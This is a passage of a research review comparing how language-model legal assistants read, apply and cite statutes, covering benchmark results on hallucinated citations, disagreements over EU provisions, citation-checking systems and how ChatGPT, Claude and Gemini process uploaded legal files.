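That reversal calls for caution because the false statements in the new versions gave amounts only 1% to 5% away from the truth, which may make them harder than the originals. GPT-4o also judged such statements correctly 80% of the time but calculated the exact tax in only 15% of the altered tax cases, so the yes/no questions may contain other clues to the answer. The direct calculations are better evidence, and on those the models still scored from 9% to 74%.

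### Why lookup and full opinions give such different pictures

A lookup question usually has one step that almost any current model can do, so scores bunch near the maximum and don't reveal differences in harder skills. An opinion has many steps, and small differences compound. Suppose one model resolves each issue correctly 98% of the time and another 90%. A typical case in *GPBam* covers eight topics, and if errors were independent, the first model would get all eight right 85% of the time and the second 43%. Real errors are not independent, and the judges gave partial credit, but the calculation shows how two models can score about the same on lookup questions and far apart on opinions.

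The supplied text contains the answer in a lookup test, but in the exam cases the provisions are only the starting point. Even a complete set of provisions would not be sufficient evidence, because the reference solutions also rely on doctrines that the statutes don't spell out.

Comparing two assistants on lookup questions therefore shows little about how they would handle a dispute. Likewise, a large gap on exam opinions does not mean that the weaker model will misreport a deadline.

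### When two readings are both defensible

So far, models have been judged against a single reference answer. The floor example shows that this isn't always possible, and Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, looked for such cases systematically. They gave nine models the text of ten EU provisions, including the right to erasure in the data protection regulation and the ban on certain uses of AI in Article 5 of the AI Act. Each model turned each provision into a decision tree, in which conditions joined by "and", "or" and their negations lead to a yes or no.

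Another model then matched the conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. Finally, a logic solver searched for every combination of conditions on which two trees gave different answers. A simplified version of one disagreement over Article 5 shows how this works. Let *C* mean that a system sorts people by race from their biometric data, *E* that it does so for law enforcement, and *L* that the data were lawfully acquired. Two models might write the ban as

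- prohibited if *C* and not *E*
- prohibited if *C* and not (*E* and *L*)

The formulas give the same result except when *C* and *E* are true and *L* is false. The solver outputs that combination, and a language model turns it into a short story for a lawyer to judge.

The 90 trees made 360 pairs, of which 304 had enough in common for a meaningful comparison. In about half of these, the two trees gave different answers on at least one combination of facts. Trees that shared most of their conditions did not agree noticeably more often than trees that shared fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's trees differed from the others in 71% of comparisons and Qwen 3.5's in 32%, though this measures how unusual a model's reading is, not how good. These figures do not measure how often the models would disagree in practice, because the solver counts every possible combination of facts, however unlikely.

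For Article 5, the story concerned a company that sells police forces a system for inferring race from faces. The system was prohibited under the trees of Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3, and allowed under those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5. The disagreement comes from a clause that exempts some handling of lawfully acquired biometric data and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Four models read the second part as a separate exemption for any police use, and four required lawfully acquired data there too. Vernie and Grabmair note that commentators also dispute this clause. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example within a single exception, while the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch and others argue that the wording supports a narrower reading. Vernie and Grabmair take no side, and a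 test that marked either group of models wrong would measure agreement with the test author's reading of the clause.

Another disagreement came from a plain mistake in Kimi K2.5's tree. EU law protects consumers against unfair contract terms that the parties did not individually negotiate. In the story, a gym manager improvised a clause limiting the gym's liability for injuries to €500 and could not prove that the customer had negotiated it. Kimi's tree required both that the business had drafted the term in advance and that it had failed to prove negotiation, so the clause was exempt from review. The trees of Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 required only one of these conditions and found the clause unfair. Vernie and Grabmair conclude that Kimi's version is wrong because the rule on proof is a safeguard for consumers, not an additional requirement.

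However, GLM-5.1 had also made a mistake about the same article. Both it and Kimi treated advance drafting as part of the definition of a term that nobody negotiated, but the article gives it only as one standard case. The solver could not flag this error as a difference between them because they shared it. So assistants that agree on how to apply a provision may both be wrong. Both may also have a respectable argument when they disagree.

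The models in this study received only the article itself. A lawyer reading the AI Act would also look at its recitals, other articles, official guidance and any court decisions. Some of the disagreements might disappear if the models had that material.

### Statutes without the case law

Courts interpret statutes, fill their gaps and sometimes override them. A search of statutes alone can miss all of this without any sign that something is missing. German public law has many doctrines that the legislature never named, such as the *Rücksichtnahmegebot*, a duty to consider the interests of neighbours when building. *GPBam* reports that doctrinal terms like this appear in 38.5% of the court decisions in its collection but only 0.39% of the statute passages.

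*Judgement Day* (Murugapandian, 2026) argues that supplying a statute without the decisions that modify it can be worse than supplying nothing. It calls this effect "statutory myopia", in which a model follows the text in front of it and disregards an overriding rule learned in training. The test used 239 questions from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. The questions covered hearsay (94), how distinctive a trademark is (95), and whether a court has jurisdiction over a defendant (50). GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them first from memory and then with retrieved legal text from which the software had removed the controlling precedent.

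| Model | From memory | With statutes, precedent withheld | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 85% | 76% | −9 |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | −8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 75% | −6 |

All three models got worse, and the gap between them narrowed slightly, from five points to three. Sharing the same incomplete text made them a little more alike because the better ones lost more. (Murugapandian also reports an overall drop from 87% to 78%, but none of the three models had started as high as 87%, so the separate figures are a better guide.)

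Almost all of the loss came from the hearsay questions, where accuracy fell from 77% to 56%. Accuracy fell by two points on jurisdiction and did not change on trademarks, where no precedent overrides the definitions. For hearsay, the models received the Federal Rules of Evidence, which admit some out-of-court statements, such as those made in the excitement of an event. They did not receive *Crawford v. Washington*, the Supreme Court decision that excludes some of these statements from criminal trials because defendants have a right to confront witnesses. According to Murugapandian, the models had learned about *Crawford* but applied only the rule in the prompt.

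The drop in accuracy is large, but that explanation is doubtful. LegalBench's hearsay task asks whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay, not whether a court would admit it, so *Crawford* should not affect the reference answers. A model that read about the exceptions may have confused "admissible" with "not hearsay". Murugapandian also checked 25 failures by hand, with mixed results. In 60% of them, the retrieved text was relevant but lacked the overriding rule, while in the other 40% it was not relevant enough. He did not test the models with *Crawford* included, which would have shown whether the missing precedent was the cause. He acknowledges that the setup was an artificial worst case and that he ran no formal statistical tests.

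The experiment gives good reason to think that instructions matter. Each model answered in three roles, and *Technical Setup of "Reasoning Over Recall"*, a note by the same researcher, gives the wording. The textualist instruction was to "interpret strictly by ordinary meaning" and to ignore intent and consequences. Under it, the loss reached 12.1 points for DeepSeek R1. Under the instruction to focus on fairness and real-world impact, the loss was as small as 3.8 points, for Gemini. A vendor's instruction to stick closely to the supplied text is a sensible precaution against invented law, but it may make the assistant more vulnerable when that text is incomplete.

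Adding material from court decisions does not necessarily solve the problem. In the German exam cases, supplying headnotes in place of statutes changed the seven models' scores by between −1.4 and +2.0 points, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. The kind of secondary material may matter more than the amount. *GPBam* cites research on German employment contracts in which condensed guidelines on how to examine a clause helped models more than full legal texts, which helped only moderately. So two assistants with identical statutes could still differ if one vendor also supplies such guidelines.

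## Whether an answer is supported by the provision it cites

Anyone can look up the provision a model cites, even though most people can't check its legal reasoning. This only helps if the provision exists, applies to the case and supports the statement it is cited for. Two assistants that reach the same conclusion from the same statutes can still differ in whether their citations meet these conditions.

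### Five ways a citation fails

The Texas tenant in the earlier example asks after five weeks whether the deposit is overdue. Section 92.103 gives the landlord 30 days, but section 92.107 excuses a landlord who doesn't have the tenant's forwarding address in writing. The table shows how a citation can fail in an answer to this tenant or, in one row, to a tenant in California.

| Failure | Example |
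|---|---|
| Invented provision | "The landlord is late under section 92.999." Chapter 92 has no such section. |
| Real provision with different content | "The landlord had 30 days under section 92.104." That section governs deductions. |
| Right section, wrong paragraph | A Californian reads "21 days under section 1950.5(g)(1)". The deadline is now in (h)(1). |
| Right rule, wrong jurisdiction | The Texan reads "21 days under section 1950.5 of the California Civil Code". |
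| Rule without its decisive condition | "The landlord had 30 days under section 92.103 and is late." The answer omits the forwarding address. |

An answer that omits a condition is much harder to catch than one that cites an invented section. A lookup finds nothing for an invented section, but when only a condition is missing, the cited section is real, on topic and contains the deadline the answer gives.

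A citation such as "Article 5" can also be too vague to check if it doesn't name the law. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (Nguyen, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20 legal instruments, including the Labour Code and its decrees. An article number from its reference citations appeared in 6.1 of these instruments on average, and only three of 572 numbers appeared in just one.

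### Judging the claim by its legal warrant

*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) argues that researchers should treat legal hallucination as a failure of *legal warrant*. A claim has warrant if the cited source exists, supports the claim, applies to the user's jurisdiction and situation, is current for the relevant date and has the legal force the answer gives it. The paper writes this as a relation W(*c*, *a*, *k*) between a claim *c*, an authority *a* and a legal context *k*. The same claim with the same citation can therefore have warrant for one user but not another.

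In their main example, someone has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. An assistant answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule is real and current, and it sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil cases, such as a suit against a private company. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A person who gets this answer on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file.

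The warrant test checks whether the cited authority covers this user for each *consequential claim*, meaning one that could change what the user does. The statement that Rule 4(a)(1)(A) gives 30 days is true, so it could pass a factual check, but it fails the warrant test if the rule doesn't cover the user. The test also assesses whether the system should have answered, narrowed the answer, asked for a missing fact, given a warning, corrected the question or abstained. A flat refusal to discuss appeal deadlines contains no false statement, but it fails because the system could have explained both deadlines.

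Taranukhin and Shwartz would also weight errors by the harm they could do:

weighted error = total weight of unwarranted claims ÷ total weight of all consequential claims

Suppose an answer makes three consequential claims, with illustrative weights of 1, 1 and 3. If only the claim about the deadline, weighted 3, is unsupported by the provision it cites, the weighted error is 3/5, even though only one of the three claims is unsupported.

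To try out their labels, they wrote three answers to each of six questions: a confident default answer, a refusal and a properly limited answer. All 18 answers passed the tests for using real, relevant sources, but under their labels only seven responded adequately to the user. They designed the questions to produce this gap, so the exercise shows that the labels can be applied, not how often real systems fail.

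The main practical objection to checking warrant is the expert time it takes, which would be 125 to 250 hours for a first test of 250 questions. An ordinary correctness score would also catch the error about Veterans Affairs, because the reference answer would be 60 days. Checking warrant is worth the time only if it often separates answers with the same correctness score. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept this, and write that their case would be weaker if warrant measures rarely changed an evaluation's outcome.

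### Equal accuracy, unequal support

*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of tenancy law in New South Wales, offers some evidence that they would, although it uses its own measures. The researchers built five versions of one system, each adding a safeguard to the last. All five used Llama 3.1 8B and the same fixed collection of tenancy law. Two legal experts labelled the responses to 300 test questions.

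*Answer accuracy* is the share of questions on which the substantive outcome matches the reference. A *hard failure* is a response with at least one of seven serious errors, such as materially wrong law, a fabricated citation, an unsupported deadline or amount, or an answer given when the system needed to ask for more facts. A response is *trustworthy* only if

(1 − *h*) × *z*(law) × *z*(evidence) × *z*(decision) = 1

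where *h* is 1 for a hard failure and 0 otherwise. Each *z* is 1 if the response meets the criteria on that point and 0 if it does not, and the formula leaves out any point that the question does not call for. One zero makes the whole product zero, so good evidence cannot compensate for bad law.

| Version (each adds to the one above) | Accurate | Trustworthy | Hard failure | Legal claims fully supported |
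|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation from retrieved text | 82.3% | 58.7% | 20.7% | 70.2% |
| Checks that the law applies to this tenancy | 83.0% | 65.7% | 15.7% | 77.8% |
| Builds the answer from selected evidence | 83.7% | 72.0% | 11.7% | 84.5% |
| Checks each claim against its citation | 83.7% | 78.0% | 8.0% | 91.2% |
| Chooses whether to answer, ask, decline or refer | 84.0% | 82.3% | 5.7% | 92.0% |

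The third and fourth versions each reached the correct outcome in 251 of 300 responses, but the fourth gave 18 more trustworthy responses and 11 fewer hard failures. In the first version, at least 71 of the 300 responses had the correct outcome but were not trustworthy.

Liang and colleagues report significance tests only for the first version against the last, where the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant but the other gains were. The gap between the two equally accurate versions is less certain because the study reports no test of it. The fourth version chose the expected type of response only 69% of the time, yet 78% of its responses counted as trustworthy. The experts must therefore have accepted some unexpected choices as safe, but the study does not explain when.

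A model can also answer correctly but cite the wrong provision. In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, Liao (2026) gave four models 238 multiple-choice questions from the Taiwan bar exam, with no statutes in the prompt. Liao told the models to reason step by step and did not mention citations, but they cited provisions anyway. Liao then used software to compare the citations with the provision that governs each question.

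In criminal law, between 24% and 42% of responses, depending on the model, chose the right option without citing the governing provision. Another 15% to 22% cited that provision but chose the wrong option. In civil law, 33% to 63% of responses chose the right option without citing the governing provision. Some of these cited nothing, but across both subjects, 18% to 41% of responses chose the right option and cited only other provisions.

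These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Strict matching counts a relevant alternative provision as a miss, and a model can reach the right option by eliminating the others. Supplying the statutes would presumably also lower the rates.

In a follow-up experiment, Liao added one sentence that allowed the models to leave out an article number when unsure. For three of the four models, the share of civil-law responses with an article citation fell to about 5%, from between 71% and 90%, while accuracy changed by less than one point. For the fourth, Qwen3.6 Flash, the share fell from 96% to 57% and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. So a vendor's standing instructions can change how often an assistant cites the law with little effect on its accuracy. An answer with citations may look better researched without being more likely to be correct.

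### Two retrievers and four models on European law

The Taiwanese models had no statutes to read, but *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tests systems that are given them. It has 149 questions in English on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 drafted the questions and answers, and a legal expert checked them. Two retrievers, BM25 and an embedding model called E5, each supplied four models with ten passages per question, so models using the same retriever received the same passages.

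The team's follow-up paper, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, reports how often the systems made unsupported claims. Software split each answer into short factual claims and compared each with the reference text. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one claim the software marked as unsupported.

| Model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
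|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 36.2 | 8.3 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 | 20.1 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1 | 21.5 | 41.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 32.1 |

With the same BM25 passages from the civil code, GPT-5 made an unsupported claim in one answer out of 12 and Llama in almost half. Identical passages did not make these models equally reliable. The ranking also changed with the retriever. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of unsupported claims on the civil code with BM25, but with E5 it did worse than GPT-4 and Mixtral.

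Longer answers make more claims that could be unsupported, so a rate per answer is somewhat misleading. With BM25 retrieval, GPT-5 and Mixtral each had at least one unsupported claim in 20.1% of their GDPR answers. But GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer and Mixtral about 10, and the share of unsupported claims averaged 1.5% for GPT-5 and 3.4% for Mixtral. Most of the affected answers contained a single unsupported claim.

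The type of question affected the weaker models most. On the civil code with BM25, Llama and Mixtral each made unsupported claims in 75% of answers to factual-recall questions, which ask for details such as a date or a citation, while GPT-5 made none. There were only 24 such questions.

Das and colleagues also wrote questions for three kinds of user: citizens, civil officers and legal experts. The follow-up paper concludes that experts' questions generally led to fewer hallucinations. That holds for some systems, such as Llama with BM25, which had an unsupported claim in 26% of its civil-code answers to experts, 72% to officers and 80% to citizens. But GPT-5 did worse with experts, at 12%, than with officers or citizens, both at 3%. With E5, its rate was 31% for experts and 6% for citizens. An assistant's results with lawyers therefore don't show how well it will serve laypeople, and neither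 do another assistant's results.

All of these rates depend on the software that checks the claims, which Das and colleagues tested against their expert's labels. It was fairly good at recognising supported claims, with F1 scores of 79% on the GDPR and 86% on the civil code, but its F1 scores for claims that contradicted the law were 4% and 28%. On the GDPR, it found one of seven contradictions and raised about 37 false alarms. The follow-up paper also gives "strict" rates that count only contradicted claims. Several of these are higher than the ordinary rates, which is impossible if both measures use the same labels and reference text, so the strict rates are best ignored.

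### Questions that assume a false rule

Some questions contain a false premise. For example, one question in the European test is how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of the systems answered as if it did.

Supplying the law is of limited help here, because a search on this question will probably return real articles about assessments and safeguards, none of which mentions a public registry. Statutes seldom list the duties they do not impose, so nothing in these articles directly contradicts the user. To answer well, the model has to detect that the supposed duty is missing and correct the user.

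The original test had only 13 questions of this kind, and GPT-5 did well on them, making an unsupported claim in at most one answer in five. A legal expert then wrote 142 new questions, including 26 with a false premise about the GDPR and, judging by the percentages, 31 about the civil code. The table shows the percentage of answers with an unsupported claim for these and for the expert's general research questions.

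| System | GDPR, general | GDPR, false premise | Civil code, general | Civil code, false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with GPT-5 | 15.6 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 32.3 |
| BM25 with GPT-4 | 21.9 | 23.1 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| BM25 with Llama | 34.4 | 53.9 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| E5 with GPT-5 | 15.6 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 38.7 |
| E5 with GPT-4 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| E5 with Llama | 28.1 | 30.8 | 19.2 | 54.8 |

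Answers to questions with false premises contained unsupported claims more often in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and GPT-5 no longer appeared resistant to such premises. On the civil code with E5, GPT-5 made an unsupported claim in 39% of its answers to these questions, compared with 6% for GPT-4, although both had the same passages. The rate of unsupported claims is an imperfect measure of how often a model accepted the premise, because an answer can reject the premise and still contain an unsupported claim about something else.

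People without legal training are especially likely to ask questions that assume the wrong rule, because they often start from one they half remember. A Texas tenant who has read about California law might ask what to do now that the landlord's 21 days to return the security deposit have passed. A good assistant would first explain that the period in Texas is 30 days. An assistant that only explains how to demand the deposit could cite real Texas sections throughout and still leave the tenant with the wrong deadline.

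### Supplying the law on the Japanese bar exam

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) tested more directly whether statutes in the prompt prevent bad citations. Three models wrote essays on 21 questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams, first from the question alone, then with sample answers from earlier exams, and then with the sample answers and the relevant statutes, which a legally trained researcher had selected.

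A law graduate labelled every mention of a law or court decision in all 189 essays. A mention counted as a hallucination if its name or number did not match a real source, or if a quotation contradicted the source.

| Model | Question only | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% | 17.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| o3 | 34.7% | 30.8% | 22.8% |

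Adding the statutes cut Claude 3 Opus's rate of invented or wrong authorities from 17.6% to 5.1%, but GPT-4o's only from 11.5% to 10.2%. The same legal text can therefore help one model much more than another, in this case enough to reverse which had the lower rate. The models were released in 2024 and early 2025, so these percentages should not be read as estimates for current ones.

GPT-4o's low starting rate makes it look better than it is. With the statutes supplied, it mentioned 166 authorities in 21 essays, while Claude mentioned 356 and o3 mentioned 552, so GPT-4o had fewer chances to make a citation error. Its essays also got the lowest marks from the law faculty members who graded them. With the statutes, GPT-4o averaged 17.6 out of 100, compared with 30.5 for o3 and 37.1 for Claude.

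The prompts contained statutes but no court decisions, which may explain many of the remaining errors. Across all the essays, 67% of the mentions of court decisions were hallucinations, compared with 15% of the mentions of laws. The labels also cover only some kinds of citation error. If an essay gave the number of a real article and did not misquote it, the citation would have counted as correct even if the article did not support the argument.

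### Checking the answer after the model has written it

An assistant can also test its citations before showing the user an answer. The simplest check compares the cited text with the statute book. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a version used to train models. Software extracts the name, number and content of each cited provision, then finds the real provision with the most similar text. It searches by content because a model often gets the substance of a rule roughly right even when it gets the details wrong. A check like this should expose invented provisions and wrong numbers, but it may pick the wrong match when neighbouring provisions use almost the same words.

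An exact text match is not enough to check quotations. *GRACE*, the Canadian test, reports that its model often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that mattered and skipped the text between them. Lawyers quote this way too, but an exact match would reject it as fabricated. The software therefore looks first for the exact string, then ignores spacing and formatting, then ignores quotation marks and section notes, and finally splits the quotation into fragments and looks for each one. If any fragment is missing from the act, the quotation fails.

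But a genuine quotation can still mislead by leaving out an exception. The Texas deadline provision begins with "Except as provided by Section 92.107". An answer that quotes only the text after those words would pass even the exact-match test, but the reader would not learn that the exception exists.

The next kind of check is whether the source supports the claim. The difficulty is distinguishing support from mere relevance. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), which deals with court decisions, includes this distinction in its instructions to the checker. The checker must confirm that any quoted words appear on the cited page, and must reject a page that discusses the right area of law but doesn't support the specific claim.

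*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a model, one to write the answer and one to check its support. The checker, called the Critic, receives the question, the retrieved passages and the finished draft. It does not see the reasoning of the writer, called the Drafter, because that might lead it to repeat the same mistake. The Critic labels each claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or cited to the wrong source. Judged against two annotators with legal training, about 80% of the claims it flagged were weakly supported, and it flagged 88% of all the weakly supported claims.

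In one example, the Critic rejected a statement that a contract did not address ownership of intellectual property, because the cited clause was about sharing revenue. The statement may well have been true. No single clause can show that a contract does not address something, so checking each claim against its cited clause can penalise the right answer to a question with a false premise. This check can also miss an exception that the retriever never found. A Critic given only the 30-day rule has no text it can use to test the claim that the landlord is late.

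Qian and colleagues compared GANDR with five other systems on 185 legal questions. All six used the same model, search index and citation instructions. Each system answered between 51% and 72% of the questions correctly. When an answer also had to cite at least one passage and every citation had to lead to a passage the search had returned, the range widened to between 22% and 71%. The low figures are partly due to the stricter score counting a badly formatted citation as a failure. Even so, the software around a model can greatly affect whether a reader can follow its citations.

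GANDR ranked first, but not because of the Critic. The system accepted 98.6% of drafts in the first round because they had the required structure, regardless of the Critic's findings. When it had to rewrite drafts until nearly every claim passed the Critic, its strict score fell from 71% to 48%.

Automatic correction achieved little in the Vietnamese study either. Nguyen and colleagues' software first checked that the retriever had returned each cited article and that the claim had not ignored words in the article such as "must not" or "except for". A model then checked for contradictions. The system rewrote claims with a bad citation or a contradiction, but left claims that missed an exception unchanged because rewriting them might have introduced another distortion. Citation scores rose by two to three points out of 100, and nothing else reliably improved. Flagging a claim so that the user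 checks the statute may be more useful than correcting it automatically.

The most thorough check is a *verification agent*, a model that looks up the sources itself. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested several of these agents on excerpts from American legal briefs and on model-written summaries of court rulings. The researchers planted errors in half of the excerpts. The agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions.

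An agent built on GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, running Opus 4.8, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong. A lawyer who wants to miss as few errors as possible might prefer the GPT-5 agent, while one with little time might prefer Claude Code. The GPT-5 agent caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated rulings, but only 53% of wrong page references, partly because free copies of decisions often lack the official page numbers.

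Missing sources also caused false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. The agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors, while the GPT-5 agent flagged 25% because it more often looked elsewhere first. In a review of three types of error, 37% of the errors the GPT-5 agent missed were ones it had not finished checking when it reached its 30-step limit.

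Statutes should be easier to verify than court decisions, because governments generally publish them for free and number their paragraphs. An agent could also follow the Texas deadline to its exception, which a checker limited to the retrieved passages can't do. But the agent would still need the version in force on the relevant date. If it looked up today's text, it could flag a correct citation to an older paragraph number as an error.

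## Uploading the same files to different commercial assistants

When someone uploads the same PDF of an act to ChatGPT and Claude, the two models may receive quite different prompts. Each product extracts the text, includes some or all of it in the prompt and adds its own instructions. The companies describe some of these steps on their help pages, which they revise often.

### From the file to the prompt

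Material can be lost as soon as software converts a file to text. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, in November 2026 Claude analyzed both text and images in PDFs of up to 100 pages, analyzed only the text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages, and rejected longer ones. Claude would therefore miss the formulas in a code of 101 to 1,000 pages that shows them as images, as some Korean fire-safety provisions do online.

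With ChatGPT, it matters where the user puts the file. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* (November 2026) explains that ChatGPT can read images in a PDF attached to a chat, but may leave them out if the user saves the PDF to a project (a workspace whose files are available to several chats). Google's NotebookLM, a tool for asking questions about a chosen set of documents, has a different gap. Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook* (August 2026) warns that it does not import footnotes from Google files. If a user keeps an annotated statute in Google Docs with the amendment history in footnotes, the model will not see that history. (Google renamed the product Gemini Notebook in July 2026, as Woodward announced in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (2026).)

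An assistant may accept a file without its model processing all of it. Every model has a *context window*, the largest amount of text it can process at once, and products differ in how they handle files that exceed it.

| Product | Largest file | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 512 MB or 2 million tokens | The first 110,000 tokens, plus search results (about June 2026) |
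| Claude project, paid plan | 30 MB | All the files, or search results once the files approach the limit of the context window (November 2026) |
| Gemini app | 100 MB | Up to 32,000, 128,000 or 1 million tokens, depending on the plan (May 2026) |
| Gemini Notebook | 200 MB or 500,000 words | Up to 1 million tokens (October 2025), with a search when there are many sources (May 2026) |

OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* gives the most detail. If a single file exceeds 110,000 tokens, its opening goes into the prompt and the rest goes only into a search index. If several files together exceed the limit, the software first divides 55,000 tokens evenly among them. It then divides another 55,000 in proportion to what remains of each.

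If a user uploads a 400-page act, the prompt has room for roughly the first 172 pages, based on OpenAI's estimate that 128,000 tokens is about 200 pages. If the user then adds 100 pages of regulations, the prompt includes only about 117 pages of the act, because the regulations take up the other 55.

Claude can change its method too. According to Anthropic's *What are projects?*, projects on paid plans switch to RAG automatically as their files approach the limit, which expands their capacity up to tenfold. Claude then uses a search tool instead of loading all the files, as Anthropic explained in 2025. Adding a file to a project can therefore change how Claude handles an act already in it. Anthropic has also begun moving some users to a redesigned version of projects, so two colleagues may be using different versions.

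Google lists the Gemini app's context window as 32,000 tokens for free users, 128,000 on the Plus plan and 1 million on Pro and Ultra. Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* warns that answers about oversized files may miss details, but it does not explain whether the app truncates these files, searches them or does something else. In June 2026, Android Authority's *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* reported complaints that Gemini chats fell short of the advertised 1 million tokens.

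None of these help pages says how long the passages the apps search are or how many they keep. The closest figures are for a separate file-search tool that OpenAI sells to developers. A forum post from around May 2025, *File Search pricing (retreive the docs info)*, gives the tool's defaults as passages of 800 tokens, each overlapping the next by 400, with at most 20 in the prompt. Twenty passages that don't overlap would hold 16,000 tokens, or about 25 pages. Twenty consecutive passages from the act would overlap and cover about 13 pages. ChatGPT may use other settings.

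The number of searches can also vary. OpenAI's guide for Enterprise customers describes some models that search once per question and others that typically search two or three times, adjusting each search based on what the last one found. A model could use its second search to look for an exception mentioned in the first result. The guide still refers to OpenAI's older o-series models, so current models may behave differently.

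Each product then adds its own instructions. Anthropic lets users customize the system prompt (the standing instructions) in ordinary Claude projects, but manages the prompt itself in enterprise search, which searches a company's connected files. The same model could therefore receive the same statute with different instructions in two Anthropic products.

Citations can depend on how much of a statute the user uploads. When a source is very short, Gemini Notebook cites the whole document rather than a specific passage. A user who uploads only section 92.107 of the Texas Property Code might get a reference to the file, while one who uploads the whole chapter could get a link to the relevant words. OpenAI's Enterprise guide suggests telling the model to give the section number, title and exact text for every answer. Users could make the same request of other assistants, but this would standardize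 only the form of the citations and wouldn't change how each assistant searches the files.

### One act and two assistants

Suppose a 400-page housing act requires landlords to register with the council before they rent out a home. The duty is in section 12, on page 20. Schedule 9, on page 380, provides that "sections 10 to 19 do not apply to an excluded occupancy". Section 3 defines an excluded occupancy as one in which the occupier shares a kitchen with the landlord. A homeowner asks whether she has to register before renting her spare bedroom to a student who will share her kitchen. The correct answer is no, because this would be an excluded occupancy.

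The first assistant puts the whole act into the prompt, so its model receives all the relevant provisions. The second runs one search and keeps five passages, which cover the duty to register, the procedure, the fee, the penalty and the contents of the register. The schedule doesn't mention bedrooms, students or registration, so it ranks too low to be included. The second model answers yes and cites section 12, which is consistent with the five passages but not with the act as a whole. Even if the search had found the definition in section 3, it would not have revealed the exemption.

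The second model might well have answered correctly if it had received Schedule 9, so the two answers don't show that the first assistant has the better model. Pasting sections 3 and 12 and Schedule 9 into both prompts would show whether the models' answers still differ.

A product that works like ChatGPT Enterprise falls in between. Sections 3 and 12 are in the first 172 pages, so they would always be in the prompt, but the schedule would be there only if a search found it. Drafters usually put schedules at the end, so a product that reads a long act from the front tends to leave them out. If the drafters had put the exemption in section 13, it would always have been in the prompt.

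In the Gemini app, the result could depend on the user's subscription plan. Google equates 1 million tokens with about 1,500 pages, so the act would need about 267,000 tokens. It would fit in the Pro and Ultra context windows but not in the Plus window, which holds about 192 pages, or the free one, which holds about 48.

The first assistant could still get the answer wrong, because its model has to connect three provisions, two of which are hundreds of pages from the third.

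### Three products with the same 300 documents

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave the same documents to three commercial products, although they were testing a journalist's task. They gathered 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They wrote five questions, the broadest asking for the main arguments for a ban and the narrowest asking for those in one Supreme Court case, point by point and with page numbers.

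The researchers asked each question about samples of 10 and 100 documents and then about all 300. ChatGPT's project feature accepted only 100 files at the time, so they could not test it on the full set. One of the researchers read every response sentence by sentence and marked anything the documents did not support.

| Product, July–August 2025 | How it handled the documents | Responses with a hallucination | Average number in those responses |
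|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | Searched the project's files | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Put everything in the prompt, up to about 923,000 tokens | 6 of 15 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | Searched the files and cited its sources | 2 of 15 (13%) | 3 |

(The paper's results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini. The table follows the description of the method, which also fits the paper's other totals better.)

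ChatGPT and Gemini had the same rate, but Gemini's responses contained far more hallucinations on average. The averages imply about 24 hallucinations in Gemini's 15 responses (1.6 per response), six in ChatGPT's ten (0.6) and six in NotebookLM's 15 (0.4). By this measure ChatGPT was much closer to NotebookLM than to Gemini, though it had the advantage of skipping the largest set. Gemini made the most errors even with every document in its prompt, so putting every document in the prompt is not automatically safer than searching.

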